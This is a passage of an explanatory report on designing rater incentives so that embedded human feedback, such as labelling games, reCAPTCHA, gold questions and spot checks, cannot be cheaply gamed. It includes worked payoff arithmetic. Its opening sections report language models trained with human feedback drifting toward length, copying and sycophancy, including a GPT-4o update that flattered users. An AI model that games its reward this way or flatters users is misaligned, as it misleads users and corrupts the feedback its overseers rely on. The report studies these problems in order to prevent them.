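# Collecting feedback inside real tasks so that raters cannot cheaply game it

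## What embedded feedback is and when gaming it pays

Embedded feedback consists of judgements that people produce as a by-product of a task they are doing for another reason. In an image-labelling game such as the ESP Game, players type words for a picture to score points, and the words become labels. A paid worker reads two chatbot answers and marks the better one to earn a fee. A programmer accepts or rejects a line of code that an assistant suggests, because the program has to run, and the choice is also a judgement of the suggestion. This last kind is called implicit feedback, because the assistant's developer infers the programmer's opinion from behaviour instead of asking for it. In this report, "rater" means any of these people.

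Research on the idea developed under the name "human computation." Law and von Ahn's *Human Computation* (2011) lists games, paid marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and identity checks such as reCAPTCHA, which made people decipher scanned words before they could reach a web page. Liu and Miao's *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) compares such systems by what the user receives: points and a place on a leaderboard, access to a page, or money.

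These early systems sought answers that machines could not give, but machines can now often supply plain labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between language models and human coders closely tracked agreement among the coders, while crowd workers agreed with the coders less. Human judgement itself is now often scarcer than labels. A model can predict which answer people would prefer, but someone has to check that prediction against people. This also changes what counts as a failure. A correct label for a photograph was useful however the player arrived at it, but a preference loses most of its value to the designer if the rater took it from a shortcut or another chatbot.

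### From comparisons to a chatbot's behaviour

Developers train chatbots using preference comparisons, which are judgements of which of two outputs is better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps. A language model writes several answers to one prompt and a person picks the best (the paper used four answers; two is now usual). The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people picked. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts two scores, r1 and r2, into the probability that a person prefers the first answer: exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)). Equal scores mean 50%, and a gap of about 1.4 means 80%. Finally, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, without anyone needing to look at them. Training shifts the language model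 towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model learns from the comparisons, so a systematic error in them can become an error in the chatbot's behaviour.

A slight bias in human comparisons can become a large one in the trained model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined human comparisons of long answers to open questions, in which raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. The reward model trained on these comparisons gave scores that correlated with length at 0.72. Training a language model to raise those scores increased its average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than length. Ziegler and colleagues had found a related problem. Their summarising models became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from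 the source, perhaps because some labellers looked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

Agreement with the user can spread in the same way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that training makes a trait more common when the model's existing answers with that trait tend to get higher reward. They scored answers with public reward models and found that, on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a false belief, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added, among other changes, a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model began flattering people and validating their doubts and anger, and the company started to withdraw the update within days.

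Raters' preference for flattery appears to be modest and to depend on the setting. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded three human preference datasets and found preferred answers more agreeable than their rivals by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was +23.4 points among visitors voting on the open site Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset whose annotators came from five countries. The prompts also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the setting, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues think part of the difference reflects what each task asked its raters to do. If they are right, designers have some control over the problem through the tasks they set.

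### Why raters game a task

Gaming means earning the reward, or influencing the result, without giving the honest judgement the designer wants. The right defence depends on the rater's goal.

An effort-saver would rather not read the answers and has no stake in which one wins. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model this rater as someone who judges a fraction of the items carefully and picks at random on the rest, and the company cannot see what that fraction is. Their model does not imply malice, and they note that tired or underqualified annotators also produce poor labels.

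A reward-seeker may work hard at the wrong thing. For example, a rater might notice that reviewers tend to approve votes for answers with neat headings, and so vote for whichever answer has them. Paying this rater more makes them work harder at whatever the scoring rule rewards, so the designer has to change the rule.

A manipulator wants a particular outcome. Employees might vote for their own company's chatbot, or an organised group might try to shift a model's politics towards its own. Liu and colleagues contrast their coin-flippers with annotators who misreport their preferences to sway the aggregate, as modelled by Hao and Duan. A manipulator may read both answers carefully and then report the opposite of their judgment. A bonus of a dollar or two will rarely outweigh that motive, so the designer does better to limit how much any one person or group can move the result.

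### The effort condition

For effort-savers and reward-seekers, simple arithmetic tells a good deal. Suppose the designer pays a bonus B each time the rater wins, whatever winning means under the rules, and careful judgement costs the rater c in time and attention. Let p(careful) be the chance of winning after careful judgement and p(lazy) the chance after a shortcut that costs nothing. The careful rater expects B × p(careful) − c, and the lazy one expects B × p(lazy). For someone who goes by average earnings, care pays only if

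B × (p(careful) − p(lazy)) > c.

A flat fee doesn't affect the choice between care and a shortcut, because the rater collects it either way. High accuracy alone doesn't make care worthwhile either. If care wins the bonus 80% of the time and a shortcut wins it 75% of the time, the bonus has to be more than twenty times the cost of care.

The running example is a rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers. Careful reading costs $0.40 of time and is right 80% of the time. Guessing is right 50% of the time and choosing the longer answer is right 60% of the time, and both take almost no time. The software randomises which answer appears on the left, so always clicking left is no better than guessing. Assume for now that the designer knows the right pick for every pair and pays a bonus for each correct pick. For careful reading to pay more than guessing, the bonus must exceed 0.40 / (0.80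 − 0.50), or $1.33. For it to pay more than choosing the longer answer, the bonus must exceed 0.40 / (0.80 − 0.60), or $2.00.

| Bonus per correct answer | Careful reading, net of time | Choosing the longer answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.50 |
| $1.50 | $0.80 | $0.90 | $0.75 |
| $2.50 | $1.60 | $1.50 | $1.25 |

As the middle row shows, a designer who checked the bonus only against guessing would be satisfied with $1.50, and the rater would judge by length.

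That result is worse than 60% sounds. Raters can see length without real judgement, and everyone who relies on it makes the same mistakes. Suppose half the raters read carefully and half flip coins. The better answer then gets 65% of the votes on an average pair, and with enough raters it wins. Now suppose the second half follow length instead. In this example, the better answer is the shorter one in four pairs out of ten. On those pairs it gets only 40% of the votes (if careful readers do equally well on them), and adding raters in the same mix only makes the wrong verdict look more certain. Some evidence fits the idea that training can tolerate scattered errors. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that leaving out low-confidence labels, or workers with poor agreement rates, did not improve the reward model. But random labels can still do harm, and Liu and colleagues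 cite several studies in which noisier preferences made the final model worse.

The example's figures are round, but they have some basis in data. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work, and a comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes. At $12.50 an hour, a comparison of that length costs $0.40. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' own time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, which would raise the cost to $4 to $32 and both thresholds in proportion.

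Singhal and colleagues found that always picking the longer answer matched the recorded preference 55.7% of the time in a dataset labelled by annotators, 59.6% in one based on upvotes at a technical question site, and 63.1% in one where a language model generated the preferences. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also reports a consistent but modest lean towards longer answers.

The 80% for careful reading is generous. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement averaged 73% and ranged from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the labeller and the difficulty of the pair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 72.6% agreement among screened labellers on a different task. Labellers can agree and still be wrong. When Yang and colleagues tested the lawyers on outputs built to differ in quality, the lawyers picked the one intended to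 be better 66.9% of the time.

These lower figures raise the bonus needed for careful reading to beat the length rule, because the bonus is calculated by dividing by the gap in accuracy between the two. It rises from $2.00 to $3.08 if careful reading is 73% accurate, and to $5.80 if it is 66.9% accurate. Careful reading can also be hard to distinguish from the shortcut. Yang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length, though they point out that better legal work may simply be longer.

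### When the reward depends on another rater

The cases so far have a known answer. Often nobody knows the answer, so the designer pays each rater based on how their report compares with someone else's. The chances p(careful) and p(lazy) then depend on what the other person does, and the designer has to look for an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no rater can gain by changing only their own.

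Suppose two raters see the same pair of answers, and each earns a bonus if they pick the same one. If both read carefully and their mistakes are unrelated, they match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If one switches to the length rule and the other keeps reading, they match 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time. Reading therefore adds 12 percentage points to the chance of a bonus, which covers its $0.40 cost only if the bonus exceeds $3.33. At $4.00, neither rater gains by switching to the length rule, and guessing would do worse still. Reading carefully and reporting what they find is then a truthful equilibrium for both raters.

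Now suppose both raters always pick the longer answer. They match every time and spend nothing on reading. If only one of them starts reading, that rater spends $0.40 and matches just 56% of the time, so neither has a reason to switch. This is a low-effort equilibrium, and it holds at any bonus. Each rater nets $4.00, compared with $2.32 when both read carefully, and a larger bonus widens that difference. The raters might reach this equilibrium by collusion, coordinating their reports through a prior agreement or a signal within the task. They might also reach it without communicating, if each expects the other to pick the longer answer.

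## Choosing a task and a scoring rule that call for real judgement

Two raters who both pick the longer answer always match, and a bigger bonus gives them no reason to stop. To prevent this, the designer has to change what it takes to win. Designers of online labelling games worked on this problem in the 2000s. Their players were mostly unpaid and came for fun and points, so the rules had to make looking at the picture or listening to the song the easiest way to win.

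### Three game templates

Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, who built the ESP Game, later sorted games of this kind into three templates by what players must do to win.

In an output-agreement game, two strangers see the same item and win by giving the same answer. In the original, the ESP Game, the server pairs players at random, shows both the same picture, and lets each type as many words as they like without seeing the other's. When both have typed the same word, they score, the word becomes a label for the picture, and the next picture appears. They have two and a half minutes for fifteen pictures, and can skip one only if both choose to pass. The instructions tell players to type what their partner is typing, not to describe the picture. Honest labels help because the picture is all that the two strangers have in common. Typing "purse" for a picture of a purse has a fair chance of producing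 a match, while typing a random word has almost none.

In an inversion game, one player describes something and the other works out what it is. The describer in Verbosity sees a secret word such as "milk" and gives clues about it ("it is white"), and both players win when the guesser types "milk". The clues become a collection of common-sense facts. In Peekaboom, the describer sees a picture and a word and uncovers parts of the picture until the partner guesses the word, which records where the object is. A false clue misleads the guesser, and both players lose the round. But a clue only has to lead the guesser to the answer, so two friends could win with a private code instead of true facts. Inversion games therefore also depend on pairing strangers.

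In an input-agreement game, two players each receive an item and must work out whether they have the same one. TagATune plays each player a clip of music or sound. The players type descriptions that their partner can read, then vote "same" or "different", and score only if both votes are right. A player who describes a guitar piece as opera misleads their partner, and if the partner then votes wrongly, neither player scores.

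Output agreement is the only one of these templates that applies directly to choosing between two chatbot answers, because players can agree on a verdict as easily as on a word. The other two collect descriptions, so using them with chatbot answers instead of songs would show what an answer is like but not which answer is better.

### The ESP Game's labels and its defences

The game attracted 13,630 players in its first four months, and they produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. Von Ahn and Dabbish, in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, tested the quality of these labels. They searched for ten randomly chosen labels, and every picture that came up fitted its label. They also asked 15 people who had not played to describe 20 pictures in six words each. For every picture, at least five of the game's six labels also appeared in these people's descriptions. Another 15 people judged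 the labels directly. On average, they said they would use 85% of a picture's labels to describe it to someone who couldn't see it, and that 1.7% had nothing to do with the picture.

The 20 pictures came from those that already had more than five labels, so players probably found them easy to agree on. The tests also measured only whether labels were correct, so generic labels such as "car", "wheel" and "black" would have scored well for a picture of a 1923 Talbot.

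These results don't separate the effect of the game from that of the people playing it. *Systematic Analysis of Output Agreement Games* (Huang and Fu, 2012) reports a controlled experiment that does. Huang and Fu hired 150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate how similar 20 pairs of sentences were in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5. Some workers used a plain form. Others played a game with a leaderboard, in which they won points for matching another worker's rating and lost points for giving one far from it. On the 15 pairs that Huang and Fu kept for analysis, 68% of ratings from the full game were close to the reference answer, against 59% from the plain form. The points and leaderboard accounted for the gain. Believing that they had a live partner had little effect on the quality of workers' ratings, but it made them much keener to play again unpaid.

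This is decent evidence that rewarding agreement can produce better work than simply asking. But each sentence pair had a reference answer, and Huang and Fu had dropped the five pairs where most of their workers disagreed with it. They doubt that the result extends to tasks without a clear answer.

Players can also beat an agreement rule by agreeing on answers in advance. If a popular website told everyone to type "a" for every picture, any two of its readers would match at once. The main defence is random pairing. The ESP server starts games at 30-second intervals, so friends who log in together can't count on meeting, and it doesn't pair players who share an internet address. Someone typing "a" then wins only if their partner types it too. If 5% of players use the trick, it works about 5% of the time, which is much worse than looking at the picture.

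The trick works only once a large share of players know it. Von Ahn and Dabbish expected its spread to cause a sudden fall in the average time pairs took to agree. The server could then give many players a recorded partner, which replays someone's guesses from an earlier game. If nine games in ten used recordings of honest players, a trick known to half of all players would work only 5% of the time.

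Another defence is taboo words, the labels that earlier pairs have already agreed on for the same picture. The game displays these words and rejects them as answers, so later pairs have to find new ones. Von Ahn and Dabbish also proposed banning a pair from reusing its own answers within a session, which would limit "a" to a single picture. They also suggested accepting a label only after several pairs had agreed on it, though the version they ran required only one pair.

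Google ran its own version, the Google Image Labeler, from 2006 to 2011, and players soon found a way around random pairing. In a comment on *Google Image Labeler Game*, a blog post by Google engineer Cutts, one player complained of partners typing "carcinoma, accretion, bequeathing" for unrelated pictures. In the game's early months, players could see their partner's guesses during play and afterwards, which is apparently how the words spread between strangers. Google filtered the words out in early 2007.

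### Why players settle on common words

Players can match without any trick by typing obvious labels for the picture. A player who recognises an oak has little reason to type "oak" when the partner is far more likely to type "tree" or "green". Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, found that colours made up more than 10% of the taboo words in Google's version, and that 81% of the pictures labelled "guy" were also labelled "man".

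To find out how much players needed the pictures, they built a bot that played without seeing them. It used only the taboo words, and estimated the most likely next word from how often words had occurred together on other pictures. When the taboo words were "car" and "suv", it tried "wheels" and "vehicle" and then matched on "truck". In 205 test games with human partners, the bot found a match on 69% of all pictures and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. It typed about four words per picture and usually matched one of the partner's first three guesses, so it didn't depend on partners typing long lists.

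Even if all the bot's words were correct, a player who sees nothing can do this well, so a match is poor evidence that anyone looked. In the effort condition, this means p(lazy) is high, which leaves only a small gap between careful and lazy play for the reward to act on.

The taboo words, which were meant to force variety, gave the bot its clues, and they seem to influence people too. In *Don't Look Here*, Bodoff and Vaknin (2013) had 40 volunteers play with the taboo words either displayed or hidden. When the words were hidden, the game warned players only after they had typed one. The researchers used a standard lexical database to score how close words were in meaning. Players who could see the taboo words suggested words slightly closer to them (an average similarity of 0.21, against 0.18), and the final labels for each picture were also more alike (0.24 against 0.17). The displayed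 words may have made players think of related ones, or players may also have used them deliberately as a hint about what their partner would type next. Bodoff and Vaknin couldn't tell which, but hiding the words helps in either case.

Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, model why players match on common words. Each picture has a set of relevant words, which all players rank in the same order from common to rare. A player first chooses between low effort, which means thinking of a few words from the common end of the list, and high effort, which means thinking of the same number from the whole list, where common words still come to mind more often. The player then decides in what order to type them, and the first word that both players have typed ends the round. Every match earns the same points and time is limited, so players want to match as early as possible.

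Jain and Parkes proved that low effort, with the most common words first, is then an equilibrium. The proof holds whenever some words are more common than others. Low effort is the better choice even against a partner who makes a high effort and also types common words first. The model does not penalize effort, so the result does not depend on players being lazy. Common words work better because the partner is more likely to think of them.

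For example, in a simplified version of the model, a picture of a dog has three relevant words and each player thinks of just one. A player who makes a high effort thinks of "dog" with probability 6/11, "terrier" with probability 3/11 and "Airedale" with probability 2/11. A player who makes a low effort thinks of "dog" with probability 2/3 and "terrier" with probability 1/3, but never "Airedale".

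| Partner's effort | Player's effort | Chance of a match | Average points if rarer words earn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 56% | 0.67 |
| Low | High | 45% | 0.55 |
| High | Low | 45% | 0.55 |
| High | High | 40% | 0.58 |

If every match earns the same, only the third column matters, and low effort is better whatever the partner does.

### Paying more for rarer words

The last column of the table shows what happens if "dog" earns 1 point, "terrier" 2 and "Airedale" 4. A player whose partner makes a high effort now earns slightly more from high effort (0.58 points) than from low effort (0.55), so high effort by both players has become an equilibrium. Low effort by both is still an equilibrium, and it earns each player more points. In this example, giving more points for rare words makes careful play stable once both players have adopted it, but gives them no particular reason to start.

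For their full model, Jain and Parkes proved that high effort with the rarest words first can be an equilibrium, under conditions that a designer would have to check:

- Players care only about which word they match on and prefer rarer ones, so there must be enough time that speed no longer matters.
- Word frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of at least 1. When the exponent is exactly 1, the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. English comes close to this.
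- Each step towards a rarer word either adds a fixed number of points or at least doubles them.

This version still assumes that players don't mind effort, and that assumption matters more than before. In the cut-down example, a player who would give up even 0.04 points to avoid the extra thought goes back to low effort.

The model includes only words that fit the picture, so the designer also needs to know which words those are. Without some check on relevance, a rule that rewards rare words would give high scores to irrelevant ones such as "bequeathing". Jain and Parkes suggest awarding provisional points and revising them later, as further games reveal more of the words that fit.

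Google tried awarding more points for more specific words, with scores from 50 to 150. Robertson and colleagues judged the differences too small and too loosely tied to how predictable a word was. When they set their bot to maximize points instead of matches, its first word stayed the same 95% of the time. They proposed scoring each match in proportion to −log2(p), where p is the probability the bot gives the word. A word with a 1 in 8 chance would then earn 3 points, and one with a 1 in 1,024 chance would earn 10.

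Suppose the picture shows a frigate bird. The bot, which can't see it, gives "black" a 1 in 8 chance and "frigate bird" 1 in 1,024. A player who recognises the bird might think there is a 30% chance that the partner will type "black" and a 20% chance of "frigate bird". Those guesses are worth 0.9 and 2 points on average, so the specific word is the better one to try. The scoring rewards words that become much more likely once someone has looked at the picture, which is what the designer wants. Robertson and colleagues had not tested the idea on players. They also suggested a simpler device, a delay of around ten seconds before a common word can count as a match.

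### Letting the partners talk

The first version of TagATune had the opposite problem. It used output agreement, and players often failed to find a common word. One would type "cars on a street" and the other "traffic", and neither scored. Players passed on 36% of clips. Those who kept going found they were most likely to match on a word as general as "music".

Law and von Ahn's *Input-Agreement* describes a version of the game rebuilt on the input-agreement template, in which partners read each other's descriptions and no longer have to use the same words. Over the next seven months, players passed on 2,203 of 439,760 rounds, or 0.5%. The prototype used only sound effects and the public version used mostly music, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall in the pass rate. In the rounds that players finished, both partners voted correctly 80% of the time, compared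 with the 25% expected if both had guessed at random.

Players used the open channel for more than description. The fifty most frequent tags included "same" (12,610 times), "diff" (11,046 times), "yes" and "no". Law and von Ahn explain that players typed these to tell their partner what they had decided, and call the tags problematic but easy to filter out. They also argue that the template offers no obvious way to cheat. Neither player knows the answer at the start, each can work it out only from the other's descriptions, and both must get it right to score.

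That argument is mostly right about the answer itself. Someone still had to compare a clip with a description before a player could type "same", so the message doesn't leak an answer key. But the partner can then copy the vote without comparing anything, so the designer would be wrong to count the two votes as independent judgements.

The argument applies less well to the descriptions. A tag only has to help the partner tell the clips apart, and a few words of the lyrics or a private code can do that without describing the music. Law and von Ahn asked Mechanical Turk workers about the tags on 20 clips and kept the answers of the 80 who had spent long enough to listen. For tags that at least two players had entered, the workers said they would have used 78% to describe the music and thought 17% had nothing to do with it. For tags entered only once, the figures were 52% and 37%. Law and von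 Ahn attribute most of the 17% to words like "same", which they had deliberately left in. So the tags from the channel needed some cleaning up, and requiring a second player to enter the same tag removed much of the rest of the noise.

### When there are only two possible answers

The ESP Game's defences rely on players having thousands of words to choose from, but a preference comparison has only two options. In *Security Design in Human Computation Games*, Yu and Yan examine how having only two options affects these defences, using Cat or Dog, a game they designed for sorting pictures of cats and dogs.

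In the ESP Game, a player may type several words, and any overlap with the other player's words counts as a match. If the only possible labels are "cat" and "dog", one player can type both and the other can type either, and they will match every time without looking at the picture. They can even record the wrong label on every picture. A sudden drop in matching time no longer reveals cheating, because honest players also answer almost instantly. Taboo words introduce errors, because once players have correctly agreed that a picture shows a cat, "cat" becomes taboo and the next pair can only enter the wrong label. If each answer a pair gave were instead banned for the rest of their session, they would run out of labels after one cat and one dog.

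Yu and Yan first considered letting each player press one key per turn, "c" or "d". If the two keys differed, both players would get another turn. To show players when they could press again, a light would turn red after a player's guess and green once the partner had guessed too. With only two keys, this would reveal the partner's choice. A player who pressed "d" would know that the partner had pressed "d" if the pair won, or "c" if the light turned green again. Two strangers could therefore coordinate without a prior plan, with one pressing "d" every turn until the other noticed and did the same. After that, neither would have to look at the pictures, and they could answer faster than honest opponents.

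Their final design removes the light and allows one guess per player per round. Two teams of two now compete over each picture, and the first team whose partners give different answers loses the round. This discourages careless guessing and makes it risky to experiment with signals. It also makes the outcome harder to interpret, because a team may now win because its opponents disagreed.

In a pilot study, players labelled 1,613 pictures and got 98.26% of them right, which shows that the game works with willing players. The volunteers came mainly from Yu and Yan's own department and a local software company, and had no evident reason to cheat, so the pilot barely tested the security changes. The changes also deal only with signals that players exchange within the game. A rule that everyone knows beforehand, such as "always press d", would still produce a match whenever two players who followed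 it were paired.

When raters compare two chatbot answers, the software can shuffle the answers separately for each rater, so two people who always click left will match only half the time. This doesn't work with words, because "cat" means the same to both players. Shuffling can't hide which answer is longer, however, so raters can still use length as an easy way to match. Paying more for surprising matches, as Robertson and colleagues proposed for words, wouldn't help either. When there are thousands of words to choose from, a surprising match usually means that both players saw something, but if there are only two answers, paying more for agreement on the shorter one just gives raters a reason to pick it.

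### Games that ask for a preference

Two labelling games came close to collecting preference comparisons. In one of them, Matchin, as Law and von Ahn describe it, two players see the same pair of pictures and each votes for the one they think their partner will prefer. They score if their votes match, and the combined votes are used to rank all the pictures.

*Learning Consensus Opinion* (Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin, 2009) describes Picture This, a Microsoft game that gathered preferences for ranking image search results. Two players saw a search query and the same set of two to nine pictures, and each chose the picture they themselves thought fitted the query best. If they agreed, each earned one point for each picture in the set. The set grew after an agreement and shrank after a disagreement. Players could exchange points for prizes such as T-shirts and computer hardware, and the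 games site had discussion boards devoted to cheating.

The scoring limits what random clicking can earn. Two people clicking at random on k pictures agree with probability 1/k and then receive k points, so they average one point per round however many pictures there are. Players who agree more often than chance earn more. A fast bot could still collect many points by playing many rounds, so the designers added puzzles that bots find hard and a few test queries with obvious answers. They shuffled the pictures separately for each player so that always choosing the first one wouldn't work. They also gave no points for agreeing that none of the pictures was any good, because every pair could otherwise have chosen that option every time. Two people could still learn each other's habits, because players saw their partner's choice after each round and a pair could stay together for another game.

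Over 34 days, human partners agreed in 49% of rounds, compared with the 28% expected from random clicking. Bennett and colleagues used half the players' choices to build rankings and tested them on the other half. In predicting which picture players would choose, the rankings made about a third as many errors as the search engine's order. They also matched the judgements of paid editors reasonably well, which makes it less likely that players were agreeing simply by picking the brightest picture.

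All three statistical models that Bennett and colleagues tried made better predictions when the data included rounds in which the partners had disagreed. A designer who keeps only the matches, as the ESP Game did, therefore discards useful information. But Bennett and colleagues tested the predictions only on choices on which the partners agreed, so the results show how well the rankings capture a consensus but don't show how well they reflect people who disagree with it.

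Players were told to give their own opinion in Picture This and are told to guess their partner's in Matchin, but both games reward them for matching their partner. Suppose 70% of people prefer picture A, 30% prefer picture B, and everyone knows this. If others vote sincerely, someone who prefers B will match 30% of the time by voting for B and 70% by voting for A. A player who wants points will therefore vote for A, whatever the instructions are. If everyone does this, A gets all the votes, and the designer can't tell a mild majority from unanimity.

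Strategic voting that inflates the majority's share may be acceptable for an image search that has to show everyone the same picture first, and Bennett and colleagues wanted a consensus ranking. It does more damage to a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% preference for A corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 between the two scores. If strategic voting raises A's share to 95%, the gap grows to about 2.9, and the reward model learns a much stronger preference than the raters hold.

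Agreement scoring also discourages raters from reporting what others miss. In the running example, careful readers are right 80% of the time, and the shorter answer is better in four pairs out of ten. Suppose a careful reader concludes that the shorter answer is better. A partner who also reads carefully will agree about 64% of the time, so an honest vote is more likely to match than a dishonest one. But some raters always pick the longer answer. Once they make up more than about 21% of raters, a careful reader who prefers the shorter answer is more likely to match by voting for the longer one. A reader who does this gives the designer the same vote as someone who read neither answer.

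Bennett and colleagues saw a further difficulty in moving from pictures to text. When time is valuable, players have an incentive to decide quickly. People can judge pictures at a glance, but they may need to read documents carefully to say which is better. Chatbot answers are much more like documents, so a timed game would push raters to judge by length and layout, which they can see without reading.

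## Checking raters against known answers

Raters who earn points by matching each other can settle on the same shortcut. If the designer already knows some of the answers, each rater's pay can depend on matching those answers instead, so nobody gains from a shortcut just because other raters use it too.

### reCAPTCHA's two words

reCAPTCHA, launched in 2007 to keep automated programs out of websites, showed each visitor two distorted words from scanned books and newspapers, in random order, and asked for both. The system knew the answer to one of them, the control word. The other was a word that two text-recognition programs had read differently, or that did not appear in the dictionary. A visitor who typed the control word correctly got through, and the system counted their other answer as a vote on the unknown word. Anyone who couldn't tell the two apart had to read both.

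Each visitor's answer counted as one vote and each program's reading as half a vote. The system accepted a spelling once it had 2.5 votes, so agreement between two visitors and one program was enough. If the first three visitors agreed on a spelling that neither program had produced, the word became a control word for later visitors.

Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA* (2008), compared the system's results for 50 old *New York Times* articles with professional transcriptions. reCAPTCHA got 99.1% of 24,080 words right, against 83.5% for a text-recognition program alone. The professionals' transcripts originally contained 189 errors, almost as many as reCAPTCHA's 216. In the first year, people solved more than 1.2 billion reCAPTCHA checks and deciphered 440 million words, enough for about 17,600 books. Typing the two words in each check took them no longer than an ordinary check.

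The control word only tests whether the visitor read that word, so a visitor who can pick it out can type anything for the other. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009), a blog post, describes a group that tried to exploit this while rigging *Time* magazine's online poll of influential people. reCAPTCHA had stopped their automated voting. The group's members planned to type the control word correctly and the same obscene word for every unknown word, until the obscene word became the accepted answer so often that their programs could vote again.

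The plan failed because the group was too small. Von Ahn told the blog that reCAPTCHA served over 400 million checks a week and sent each word to several random users. The group submitted about 200,000 answers. Even if it had submitted them all in one week, it would have supplied only one answer in 2,000, and the chance that a word's first three visitors all came from the group would have been one in eight billion.

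A simpler shortcut worked better. The group wrote guidelines for spotting the control word, and members who typed only that word often got through, which roughly doubled their voting speed. Their votes counted even though they supplied no label, so the control word failed as a test of individual effort. The labels remained usable because honest users vastly outnumbered the group, a protection that a project collecting 30,000 preference comparisons doesn't have.

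Machines have since undermined the rest of the design. Google, which bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, retired the word version in 2018 and relied on image puzzles when it suspected a bot. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that an AI model could solve those puzzles with 100% accuracy, according to United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*. Google is now replacing them with QR codes in certain cases, according to heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* (2026). Scanning a code produces no label. Once a machine can do the labelling task, passing the test no longer shows that a person did it. Similarly, a correct answer doesn't show that a rater did the work if the rater could have pasted the question into a chatbot.

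### Gold questions and spot checks

Paid annotation uses the same idea in two forms. The first is the gold question, an item whose answer the designer already knows, which is mixed in with the others. The second is the spot check, in which the designer waits until the rater has answered, then picks some items at random for a trusted evaluator to judge. Either way, the rater shouldn't know in advance which answers will be checked.

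Suppose the designer checks each item with probability q, and pays the bonus B only when a checked answer is right. Care then pays only if

q × B × (p(careful) − p(lazy)) > c.

In the running example, with one item in ten checked, the bonus per checked item must exceed 0.40 / (0.1 × 0.30), or $13.33, to make careful reading better than guessing. The bonus must exceed $20 to make careful reading better than choosing the longer answer.

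With a $20 bonus, a careful rater earns an average of $1.60 per item, the same as with a $2 bonus on every item. Checking less often therefore doesn't reduce the average bonus cost, but the designer needs only a tenth as many known answers. The rater's pay also depends more on chance, which most people dislike, so a designer can't keep cutting q and raising B.

The trusted evaluator can also be wrong. If the evaluator is right with probability e and their mistakes are unrelated to the rater's, the gap between careful and lazy raters is multiplied by 2e − 1. An evaluator who is right 95% of the time raises the $20 threshold to $22.22, and one who is only as accurate as a careful rater raises it to $33.33.

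Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, study courses where students grade each other's work and teaching assistants regrade some of it as a spot check. They start from a scheme by Gao and colleagues that gives every report the same chance of being checked. If that chance is high enough, honest grading is a student's best choice whatever the other students do, which none of the agreement games could guarantee. The scheme can also need less checking than schemes that add comparisons between students.

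Zarkoob and colleagues proved that the assistants have less work if the chance of a check depends on what the student reported. In the running example, the tempting report is that the longer answer is better. Only checked votes can earn the bonus, so the designer can make that report less attractive by checking it less often. With a $20 bonus, checking 5.6% of votes for the longer answer and 8.3% of votes for the shorter one deters raters from using the length rule as effectively as checking 10% of all votes. A careful rater would have only 6.8% of their votes checked. But the designer has to know roughly how often the longer answer is better.

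### Setting a pass mark

A designer can also pay one bonus for a whole batch. Suppose a batch has 200 comparisons, including 20 gold questions, and the rater gets the bonus for answering at least 14 gold questions correctly. The second pass mark in the table is the same proportion of a longer test.

| Rater | Accuracy | Passes 14 out of 20 | Passes 35 out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 80% | 91% | 97% |
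| Picks the longer answer | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| Guesses | 50% | 6% | 0.3% |

With 20 gold questions, the pass mark turns a 20-point gap in accuracy into a 66-point gap in the chance of being paid. Reading the whole batch costs a rater $80 of time, so a bonus of about $121 is enough to make reading more worthwhile than using the length rule. The designer then pays a careful rater $110 on average, compared with $320 at $20 per checked item.

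But a rater can also read half the pairs and judge the rest by length. This rater is right 70% of the time and passes 61% of the time. With a $121 bonus, they net about $34, $3 more than someone who reads everything. Reading the last few pairs is worth the rater's time only once the bonus reaches about $210, which is still cheaper than paying by the item.

The pass mark also fails 9% of careful raters. If careful reading is only 73% accurate, which is the average agreement in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, it fails 28% of them. Losing a bonus is therefore a more tolerable penalty for failing than losing the job, which is too harsh for bad luck. Choosing gold questions so that the shorter answer is better in half of them makes the length rule no better than guessing, and lowers the pass rate of someone who uses it from 25% to 6%.

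### Double or nothing

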